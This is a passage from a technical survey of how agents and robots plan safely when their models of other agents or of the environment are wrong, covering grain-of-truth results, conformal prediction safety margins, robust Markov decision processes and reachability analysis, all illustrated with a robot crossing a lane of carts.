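That positive weight is again called a grain of truth, though the theorem's condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that no player rules out anything that has a positive probability of happening. The players do not have to experiment, but the theorem guarantees accurate forecasts only of what will happen. The waiting robot already has those, since it correctly predicts that drivers will pass without braking for as long as it waits.

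The condition is stricter than it looks because it applies to all the players at once. A player's best strategy depends on its prior, and every other player's prior must include that strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. One set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some date, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these, its best reply is also in the set, so the condition holds. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the condition because the best reply may then lie outside the set. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful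 than the environments it considers.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that learning to predict another player generally conflicts with optimising against that player. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who maximises expected payoff never needs to randomise, so suppose that both follow fixed rules. If the second player's prior includes the first player's rule, the second will learn it and then win every round. But if the first player also learns to predict, it will foresee this and change its move, so its original rule was not the best reply. At least one player must therefore fail to predict or fail to optimise.

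Nachbar's result covers many repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as a conflict between four requirements on the set of strategies that the players consider:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
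- For every strategy that randomises, the set has a fixed one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Randomising does not easily solve the problem. Dean Foster and Peyton Young pointed out in 2001 that an optimising player will randomise only if two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs makes the probability of an exact tie zero.

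### The reflective oracle and its price

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. It contains every strategy that a computer program could follow and the best replies to beliefs over the set. Their construction relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves.

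A program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then outputting the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers this program's query with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Two players who try to predict each other can also consult the oracle instead of simulating each other forever.

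The construction avoids Nachbar's result by dropping the third requirement. The set includes strategies that randomise through the oracle and that no fixed strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the set does not allow them.

In 2025 Wyeth and colleagues (who include Leike and Taylor) reported that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied the missing proof. The solution answers a question that had been open for two decades, but it relies on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. At best, a program can make guesses that eventually converge on the right answers, with no way of telling how close they are at any given moment.

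All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. A robot and a driver who have never met have no obvious reason to resolve their guesses about each other in the same way.

Even with the oracle, Bayesian players can fail if they do not know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies whose dogmatic priors keep them repeating fixed sequences. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The player who wants a match wins two thirds of the time, and the other never exploits the opponent's pattern. Players who use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game, but they must accept the risks of exploration.

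### Partners trained on themselves

Engineers often avoid modelling other agents by training an agent with copies of itself. The agent learns to expect a partner that behaves exactly as it does. Carroll and colleagues showed the weakness of this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with such a program. The pattern also held with real people, though less strongly.

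During training, the agent meets only partners that share its conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter, so in practice it has a wrong prior over types.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which layouts an agent should practise on. Choosing them by the score achieved led to better coordination than choosing them by regret, which measures how far the score falls short of the best possible one. This held in all five test layouts, but the partner was again a program standing in for a person. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports the main result given in its title and includes experiments with people.

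*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) tested an agent that helped a human with everyday routines while anticipating upcoming tasks. When the researchers removed the agent's predictions of what its teammates would do next, the routines took more steps and more time, partly because the agent could end up doing a job that a teammate was already doing. Failing to predict another agent only wasted effort in this setting, but it can cause a collision when two agents in a shared lane choose the same space at the same moment.

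The problem remains even when agents can talk to each other, as language models can. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested whether language models could work together without shared training or an agreed protocol, and found that models that did well alone often did much worse in pairs.

### Reading goals from mistaken actions

An observer can also go wrong by assuming that another agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose a person faces the original crossing problem, in which one cart in five is fast, and crosses. An observer knows that a safe crossing is worth 10 to this person and waiting is worth 8, and wants to infer how much the person minds a collision. Call that cost C. If the person knows the true share of fast carts, crossing makes sense only if

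0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × C > 8

which requires C to be negative. The observer would conclude that the person wants to be hit. If the person instead believes that one cart in a hundred is fast, crossing makes sense for any C below 190, which includes the true cost of 90. A robot that made the first inference and then tried to help could do serious harm.

The usual method for inferring goals from behaviour, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the person knows the true dynamics of the environment. It looks for payoffs under which the observed actions would be nearly the best ones given those dynamics, and treats the remaining mistakes as noise. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead start by watching a person perform tasks with known goals, and find the dynamics under which the person's actions would have made sense. They then use these inferred beliefs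 to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

Observing a person on one task is not enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they are trying to reach a flag, a model in which every action leads straight to the flag can explain anything they do. Observing them on several tasks with different goals rules out such explanations. Reddy and colleagues also tested restricting the inferred beliefs to outcomes possible in the real environment, which helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

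In a simulated grid world, the standard method failed to recover the goals of an agent with false beliefs, while the new method recovered them accurately. A method that inferred goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

The researchers also asked twelve people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The inferred dynamics had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits this. An assistant then used these dynamics to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would get them there under the real physics. With its help, players crashed less and made significantly more successful landings. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from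 2.75 to 5.25.

The study is small, and nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, so part of the benefit may have come from slower flight. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which becomes less plausible as they practise.

Knowing a partner's false beliefs is useful even when both sides want the same thing. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, study a helper that knows the true dynamics and a person who does not. Their motivating case is a self-driving car whose owner overestimates rare dangers and takes the wheel when it would be better not to. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the two models differ by at most ε in the L1 norm, a helper that wrongly assumes the person shares its model loses at most

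2δε / (1 − δ)²

compared with the best the pair could do together. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, this is 3.6 out of a possible 10, four times the simulation lemma's bound for the same numbers.

A helper that knows the person's model can instead choose its actions so that the person's response leads to a good outcome, even though it is based on a mistake. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that this greatly increased the payoff in their simulations, although finding the best such plan is computationally hard in general. The crossing robot could do something similar by driving straight into the lane, since it knows drivers take hesitation as a sign that it will give way.

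This kind of influence need not be helpful. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, Zhu and Han (2026) study networks of agents that have oversimplified models of their neighbours. Such a network can settle in a Berk–Nash equilibrium that differs from the Nash equilibrium. They show how a designer could steer the network by slightly distorting what the agents observe, while leaving their false models in place.

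## Noticing during operation that predictions are failing

The robot whose designer capped p at 0.015 never detects its mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the models in the robot's class with one another. To detect that the whole class is wrong, the robot has to check whether any of its models made the observations reasonably probable.

### A surprise test

Suppose the robot counts fast carts in blocks of ten. At the cap, the probability of three or more in a block is

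1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.015ᵏ × 0.985¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1 and 2. Any lower p makes such a block even less probable, so every model in the class puts its chance at 1 in 2,700 or less. With the true share of 0.2, it happens in 32% of blocks. A robot that stops crossing after the first such block does so after about 31 carts and six collisions on average, and loses about 560 in total. Without the test, it loses 18 per cart forever.

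The test can show that the robot's predictions are unreliable without a better model to compare with, but it doesn't show how to correct them. Three fast carts in ten might mean that fast carts are common, or that they travel in convoys. The robot therefore needs an action that is acceptable without reliable predictions, which here is waiting.

A slightly wrong model takes much longer to detect. If the true share of fast carts is 0.03, crossing is still a mistake, but checking in blocks of ten sets off the alarm only once in about 3,600 carts, by which time the robot has had over 100 collisions. Longer blocks make small errors easier to detect. An alarm set to go off at 30 fast carts in a block of 1,000 has the same false-alarm probability per block and detects this error about half the time. But if the true share were 0.2, a robot that checked only after 1,000 carts would have about 200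 collisions before its first check.

Some wrong beliefs never cause surprise. The advertising firm that overrates its baseline still ends up with accurate sales forecasts, and the robot that waits for every cart in the speed-hidden version has nothing to test. A surprise test works when even the best-fitting model fits badly, so it can catch many cases of exclusion but doesn't detect identification failure.

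### Confidence in a model of a walking person

A planner can also keep its model but rely on it less when the model predicts badly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this and tested it on a small quadcopter sharing a room with a walking person.

The quadcopter's model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and usually takes the direct route. The probability of a movement u from position x is

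P(u | x) ∝ e^(β × Q(x, u))

where Q is minus the length of the movement, minus the distance that remains to the goal afterwards. Detours have a lower Q, and β determines how improbable that makes them.

Suppose the person can step one metre forwards, backwards, left or right, and the goal is far ahead. At β = 10, the model gives the forward step a probability of over 99.9% and each sideways step about 0.005%. At β = 0.05, the probabilities are 26% and 25%, so the model treats all four steps as almost equally likely.

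Cognitive scientists call β the rationality coefficient because a person with a high β nearly always takes the best action. Fisac and colleagues reinterpret it as *model confidence*, so a low β indicates a poor model, whatever the reason. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational if the robot's model doesn't include the spill.

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. If β could take only the two values above, one sideways step would multiply the odds in favour of 0.05 by about 5,500, and it would take seven forward steps to undo this, so the robot loses confidence faster than it regains it.

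Old evidence could still delay the reaction. After 60 forward steps, it would take ten sideways steps to bring the odds back to even. To prevent this, the method moves the probabilities slightly closer to equal after each observation, which gives older observations less weight.

This is still Bayesian updating within a model class, but the class now includes a deliberately vague model. With β near zero, that model gives every movement a definite and nearly equal probability, so it can serve as "none of the above".

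To predict where the person will be, the robot runs the walking model forward for each β and averages the results, weighted by the current probabilities. As confidence falls, the prediction spreads over more of the room. The planner then rejects any point on a path where the collision probability exceeds 1%.

This limit applies to each moment separately, so a path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be close to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning makes up for it because the robot can abandon a path as the estimated risk rises.

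The experiment recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. It compared the adaptive method with a fixed β of 10 and a fixed β of 0.05.

| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Spill unknown to the robot | Adaptive method kept further away than either fixed β | Adaptive method faster than either |
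| Last part of the walk leads to an unknown goal | Similar for all three | Adaptive method several seconds faster |

The method improved safety in only one of the two settings where the model was wrong. The unknown goal may have posed little danger, since even the overconfident robot kept a similar distance. The prediction may also widen too slowly, because a low β describes someone who wanders. Nine random one-metre steps typically take a wanderer about three metres from the start, while a person walking straight to an unlisted goal would cover nine metres in the same number of steps.

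The experiment has other limits. The two fixed values are extremes, so it doesn't show whether the method would beat a well-chosen value in between. The replayed people could not react to the quadcopter. This matches the method's assumption but makes the test easier.

*Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) describes a planner for cars that estimates the gap between the control inputs it predicted for another vehicle and those the vehicle actually used. The planner uses this gap to set the size of the ambiguity set, the range of possible predictions whose worst case it guards against. This reduced collisions in the paper's driving simulations.

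### Safety margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* starts from the predictor's record of errors and doesn't require a correct model of their cause. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it as follows:

1. Train a predictor on some of the recorded movements of pedestrians or vehicles.
2. Run it on K other recordings and note how far each prediction was from the truth.
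3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, sort the errors, and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Add that error as a margin around each new prediction, and plan a path that stays outside.

With 99 past errors and δ = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. Suppose the new error is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the hundred errors is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time. This holds even for a bad predictor, because its larger past errors produce a wider margin.

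A plan needs the margins to hold at every step. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this by dividing δ by the number of steps, which is cautious and takes a lot of data. For 20 steps and δ = 0.05, each step may fail only 0.25% of the time, and a finite margin requires at least 399 recordings. In their test with simulated pedestrians, 498 of 500 trajectories stayed inside all the margins, or 99.6% against a target of 95%. In a driving simulator, the car broke its safety distance in one run out of 100. (The driving test used some smaller margins than the theory prescribes and let the planner relax the constraint, so the proof does not strictly cover it.)

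The choice of δ must depend on how bad a failure would be. Suppose 3% of carts are fast and the robot's predictor predicts that every cart will be slow. With δ = 0.05, the fast carts fall within the permitted failures, so the margin doesn't cover them and the robot crosses every time. The guarantee holds, but waiting would be better. With δ = 0.01, the margin covers the fast carts and the robot waits. Given its payoffs, the robot needs a δ of at most 0.02.

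Past errors can also be used to test whether a new error is unusually large, without a probability model. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests monitoring conformal p-values. In the simplest version, each is the share of errors at least as large as the newest one. If nothing has changed, five errors in a row should all fall in the largest tenth only about once in 100,000 times.

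### When the margin changes people's behaviour

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not affect how others move. If they do, a margin can undermine its own guarantee. Suppose a robot calibrates its margin while it always drives straight into the lane, and the margin then makes it hesitate at the edge. Drivers no longer brake for it, so the prediction errors measured during calibration are a poor guide to the errors it will now make.

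In simulations where vehicles react to one another, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that the harm can go in either direction. They compared calibrating once with recalibrating repeatedly, each time using data from the latest version of the planner. "Missed" is the share of predictions whose error exceeded the margin, and a run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

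| | Two vehicles: missed (target 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: missed (target 10%) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, predictor also retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

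With two vehicles, a single calibration made the margin much too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, the miss rate was four times the target. Using any margin still prevented most collisions. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target, but with three vehicles it was slightly too high, and the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Retraining the predictor at each calibration worked better.

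Repeated calibration still leaves a gap, because each new margin relies on data from the previous policy. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour in response to the update. Let r be the current margin and q the margin that the latest data call for. Suppose that changing the margin by one metre can increase the prediction error by at most κ metres. The next margin r′ must then satisfy

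r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

If r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the smallest safe r′ is 1.33 metres. Shrinking the margin directly to 1 metre could add as much as 0.5 metres of error, which the new margin would not cover.

The test used a simulated car, a pedestrian who moves away from it, and a predictor that leaves out this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. With a margin from a single calibration, the rate fell to nearly zero. With repeated calibration but no allowance, the rate also fell to nearly zero at first, then recovered. With the allowance, the method met the target throughout. The simulated pedestrian leaves the margin partly by backing away from the car, so these failures were not necessarily near misses.

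By contrast, every method avoided all collisions in a second test, in which a drone flew among five others. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid each other. The allowance still helped the drone make more progress, because its margin could safely shrink from 8 metres to about 1.

The guarantee depends on κ, which is itself a belief about how strongly others react. If the planner underestimates κ, the margin may be too small. The method also needs a first margin that is already safe. It cannot correct a margin in the middle of an encounter, because each update used 1,000 runs in one test and 200 in the other.

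Other work faces the same circular problem. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to the robot's latest plan, calibrates on the simulated errors, and plans again. This avoids collecting new data for every plan, but the simulator may also be wrong about how people behave. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee when several agents plan together, and adds a correction for the shift.

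Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for the current conditions, uses them to set an error margin, and widens that margin in case the model is wrong. In ten simulated environments, errors stayed within the margin at the target rate of 90%, and safety violations were almost eliminated. A margin computed from fixed data led to frequent violations when the vehicle followed its first plan to the end. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the margins were no longer reliable.

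The widening requires a limit on how far the new errors can differ from the simulated ones. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that finding this limit takes some prior knowledge. They estimate it from test data or from similar conditions. Half of their test environments supplied training data, and the others mostly lay between those. An alternative is to give more weight to past errors from situations that resemble the new one. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these weights are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions, which has limited the approach in practice.

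Even without a shift, approximations can weaken the guarantee. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) used a neural network to estimate the margin during operation, and its robot did not quite meet the 99% safety target.

### Guarantees about the long run

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the margin after every step. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

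δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate and δₜ is the rate used to set the margin at step t. The learning rate γ controls how fast δₜ changes, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which widens the next margin. A success raises δₜ by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss.

This balance keeps the average miss rate near the target for any sequence of errors, even if people change their behaviour in response to the robot. After T steps, the average can exceed δ by at most

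(δ₀ + γ) / (T × γ)

where δ₀ is the starting value. If δ₀ is also 0.1, the limit is 13% after 100 steps but 40% after ten, so it says little about a brief encounter.

A guarantee on the average miss rate doesn't limit the chance of a miss at the next step. A robot could predict perfectly in the empty corridors where it spends 90% of its day and be wrong throughout the 10% it spends around people. Its average miss rate would be 10%. A rule that widens the margin around predictions after each miss might produce its widest margins only after a person had already passed.

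With wide margins, the planner may also fail to find any path that respects them. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a frisbee 1,000 times for each of two target miss rates. When the planner found a path, the drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of runs. But the planner found a path throughout only 84% of runs at the stricter target and 81% at the looser one, compared with 87% to 98% for two other methods. The planner failed when the margin changed suddenly, and Dixit and colleagues suggest backup controllers as one remedy.

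Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, build such a backup into a robot that walks through crowds. The planner first proposes a path, treating the margins as strong preferences, and a separate check then tests whether the path really respects them. If it doesn't, the robot tries a list of simple manoeuvres, such as holding still or slowing down. If none of them passes, it brakes, and records that it had no certified action. The long-run share of steps on which the robot gets too close to someone is at most

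δ + r + (share with an undetected pedestrian) + (share with no certified action)

where r is a correction that shrinks as the robot runs for longer. It shrinks slowly, and going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. If δ is 10% and the robot has no certified action on another 20% of steps, the bound is at least 30%. This is a weak guarantee, but it counts the situations in which the backup might fail, whereas the earlier proofs assume that the planner always finds a path.

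### Whether the warning comes in time

In the crossing example, a fast cart arrives after 3.3 seconds, before the robot is across. Suppose the robot can now measure the cart's speed while crossing and can reverse instantly. Backing out takes as long as the robot has already spent in the lane, so it must notice the danger within 1.67 seconds. If a correct alarm came at 2 seconds, the robot would still be in the lane when the cart arrived.

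A *contingency planner* for a car plans an initial stretch that is safe whatever another driver intends, followed by a separate branch for each possible intention. It assumes in advance when the driver's intention will be clear enough to choose a branch. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) point out in *RACP* that if the intention is still unclear by then, the car may choose the wrong branch and collide. Their planner updates its beliefs about the driver at every step to reduce this risk, but it still chooses from a fixed list of intentions.

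Checking predictions against past data cannot reveal a danger that has never appeared in the data. If every cart so far has been slow, a model without fast carts fits perfectly. The robot should cross only if fewer than 2% of carts are fast, and it would need to see 149 slow carts in a row to conclude this with 95% confidence. With a collision payoff of −9,990, the threshold drops to 0.02% and the robot would need to see about 15,000. Either conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same.

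The response to an alarm can be dangerous too. A robot beside the lane can safely wait, but if its confidence in its predictions drops when it is already halfway across, slowing down or stopping may cause a collision with drivers who don't brake for it.

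## Planning that stays safe when the model is wrong

Several methods choose a plan that works tolerably under a range of dynamics, so they don't rely on a timely warning that the model is wrong. Each method has to limit that range, because some conceivable dynamics make every plan end badly.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Planning for the worst case goes back to the 1970s, but it became an active field in the mid-2000s, when Garud Iyengar published a paper on it in 2005 and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published another. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the planner doesn't commit to one estimate of the dynamics. Its ambiguity set contains all the dynamics that the designer considers plausible. (Many papers, including *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), call it the uncertainty set.)

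The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst case, as if an opponent could see the policy and choose whichever dynamics in the set would harm it most. In the simplest version, this gives the worst-case Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + δ V(s′) )

The minimum runs over all the dynamics P in the ambiguity set. The rest is the ordinary Bellman equation.

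For the crossing robot, the upper end of the ambiguity set works much like the earlier cap on its prior. With a set from 0 to 0.05, the robot now waits from the first cart, but with a set from 0 to 0.015, it still crosses. Both sets exclude the true share of 0.2, and the wider one protects the robot only because it extends past the decision threshold.

An exercise in Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that if an agent builds its set of possible models from random data, and the set contains the true model with probability 95%, then the policy earns at least its calculated worst case with probability at least 95%. The result does not limit how badly the policy can perform when the set excludes the true model.

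Building such a set may be the hard part. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the standard methods need roughly accurate estimates for every state. To get them, the agent would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, say that most work on learning robust policies instead takes its training data from a simulator at the centre of the set. This works only if the simulator is accurate enough for the set around it to include the real environment.

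The equation also lets the imaginary opponent choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. This assumption, a form of *rectangularity*, can make the planner too cautious. Suppose a route crosses two lanes, and the robot knows that at most one of them has fast carts, which make up at most 3% of its traffic. Crossing both lanes is worth at least 20 − 3 = 17, while waiting at both is worth 16. With a rectangular set, the robot has to treat both lanes as dangerous at once, so crossing looks worth only 7 per lane, or 14 in total, and the robot waits at both. Planners accept this caution because planning with general sets can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows that for such sets, even finding the worst case of a given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

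Worst-case planning can also remove the incentive to learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two actions every second step. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that remembers its first result and acts on it earns 4.29 out of a possible 4.74, while one that tosses a coin each time earns only 2.37. If the ambiguity set also includes the case where both actions succeed half the time, learning can't help in that case. Both agents then have a worst case of 2.37, so the criterion ranks them equally.

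### Avoiding every place an obstacle could be

*Reachability analysis* uses limits on how an obstacle can move instead of probabilities. In its simplest form, the planner assumes only that the obstacle can't exceed some top speed v. After t seconds, the obstacle can be anywhere within v × t of where it started, so the planner keeps out of that whole region.

A pedestrian with a top speed of 2 m/s could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 2 metres after one second and 10 metres after five. The circle's area grows with the square of the time, from about 13 to 314 square metres. If the planner looks far ahead in a busy place, the circles soon cover all the free space and the robot freezes.

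In the crossing example, a cart that is 10 metres away and has a top speed of 3 m/s could arrive after 3.3 seconds. The robot needs 4 seconds to cross, so it waits for every cart, without needing an estimate of p. But if the designer sets the top speed at 2 m/s, the earliest possible arrival is 5 seconds. The robot then crosses every time, and every fast cart hits it. Any assumed top speed below 2.5 m/s has the same result. Setting it too high is safer but makes the robot wait longer than necessary. At an assumed 10 m/s, the robot would need 40 metres of clear lane before crossing, when 12 would be enough.

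A planner can keep the forbidden region small by looking only a short way ahead and always having a way to stop. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) build a planner in which every plan ends with braking to a standstill. While the robot carries out the first part of a plan, it looks for a new one. If it doesn't find one in time, it brakes as planned. The planner therefore needs predictions only up to the moment the robot would come to rest. If replanning and stopping took one second in total, the pedestrian's circle would have a radius of 2 metres instead of the 10 that a five-second plan requires.

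Vaskov and colleagues prove that the robot is never at fault in a collision, as long as its predictions contain every obstacle at every moment. The robot met this standard in thousands of simulations, and they also demonstrated the planner on a Segway and a small electric vehicle. However, they count a stationary robot as never at fault, so the guarantee would hold even if the robot stopped in the middle of the lane and a cart hit it. They chose this definition because no planner can rule out all collisions. On a motorway, for instance, any nearby driver could deliberately cause one.

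### Distributionally robust and penalised criteria

A planner can also guard against a range of probability distributions without treating every possible movement as equally serious. In *Moving Obstacle Avoidance*, Wei, Dixit and colleagues (2022) generate many forecasts of an obstacle's path and calculate their mean and spread. Their planner then sets a *distributionally robust* limit on the collision probability, which means the limit doesn't depend on the forecast errors following a particular distribution, such as a normal distribution.

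This kind of protection requires wide safety margins. For any distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). To keep that probability below 5%, a planner needs a margin of 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 if it could assume a normal distribution. For 1%, the margins are 9.9 and 2.3. Even the wider margin depends on the mean and spread being right, and the forecast's mean may be far off if a driver brakes unexpectedly. Wei and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated drone avoiding objects such as a thrown ball and a frisbee, so the tests did not involve predicting intentions.

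An ambiguity set has a sharp edge. If it ends at 0.05, the planner takes a share of 0.05 entirely seriously and ignores 0.051. *Penalised* criteria replace the edge with a charge that rises with distance from the agent's model. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses a criterion of this kind. For a single model q, the value of an action is

min_p ( expected payoff under p + KL(p ‖ q) / λ )

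The imaginary opponent can choose any distribution p, but the penalty grows as p moves away from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern that its model is wrong. If λ is close to zero, the penalty is large enough to keep p near q, and the result is close to the ordinary expected payoff. If λ is very large, the agent plans for the worst outcome that has nonzero probability under its model. An agent with several models calculates this value for each and averages the results, weighted by its posterior.

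Suppose the share of fast carts in the crossing robot's model is 0.01. The robot crosses when λ is 0.005, because crossing is then worth 8.7, but waits when λ is 0.02, because crossing is then worth only 6.9. It switches from crossing to waiting at a λ of about 0.013, where the opponent's best choice is to raise the share to 0.035.

Lanzani lets λ depend on how well the agent's models have explained the data so far, measured by the gap in log-likelihood between the best of those models and the best unrestricted alternative. As an illustration, suppose λ equals the average gap per cart. For the robot whose designer capped p at 0.015, λ then settles at 0.35 in the speed-seen version. This is far above 0.0056, the value at which the robot switches to waiting, so it stops crossing.

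In the speed-hidden version, the robot alternates between waiting and crossing. While it waits, it observes nothing, which its models predict perfectly, so the average gap shrinks until crossing looks acceptable again. The robot then crosses, meets fast carts and returns to waiting. In the long run, it crosses in front of about one cart in 63 and loses about 0.3 per cart, compared with 18 if it always crossed. It would cross less often if λ responded more strongly to the gap. Lanzani finds similar cycles in a model of central banks. The bank's models explain the results of a cautious monetary policy well, so the bank becomes bolder, then becomes cautious again when the models fail.

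Lanzani shows that an agent that is too lenient towards its models ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern that they might be wrong. An agent that is too demanding ends up planning permanently for the worst case if its models are wrong. A likelihood-ratio test is the only approach that secures the safe payoff when every model is wrong and also leaves no long-run regret when one of them is right. But the test adds protection only when no model in the class fits the data well. It doesn't help the robot with the Beta(1, 99) prior, whose model class contains a value of p that fits well, however little weight the prior gives it.

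*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) applies penalised criteria to games. In its equilibrium, each player picks the best action given a set of beliefs about the others that the player's own observations can't rule out. Unlike players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, these players also suspect that all of these beliefs may be wrong.

As a result, a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise may stop being an equilibrium even if everyone's beliefs are correct. For example, a robot that correctly puts p at 0.02 expects 8 from either action, so it would be willing to choose at random. If it also guards against its model being slightly wrong, it strictly prefers to wait, because only the payoff from crossing depends on the carts. Formenti also finds that more informative observations leave fewer equilibria. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not always add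 equilibria, although earlier work on players who trust their set of beliefs would suggest that it does.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that builds its ambiguity set from its own posterior. It adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models.

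The protection depends heavily on β. The robot that considers only two values of p, 0.01 and 0.2, gives the true value of 0.2 a prior weight of one in a million. With β at 0.95, it ignores the dangerous value until that value's weight reaches 5%. An ordinary Bayesian robot changes its plan at almost the same point, after about 26 carts. With β at 0.999, the robot changes its plan after about 16 carts. To wait from the start, it would need a β of at least 0.999999.

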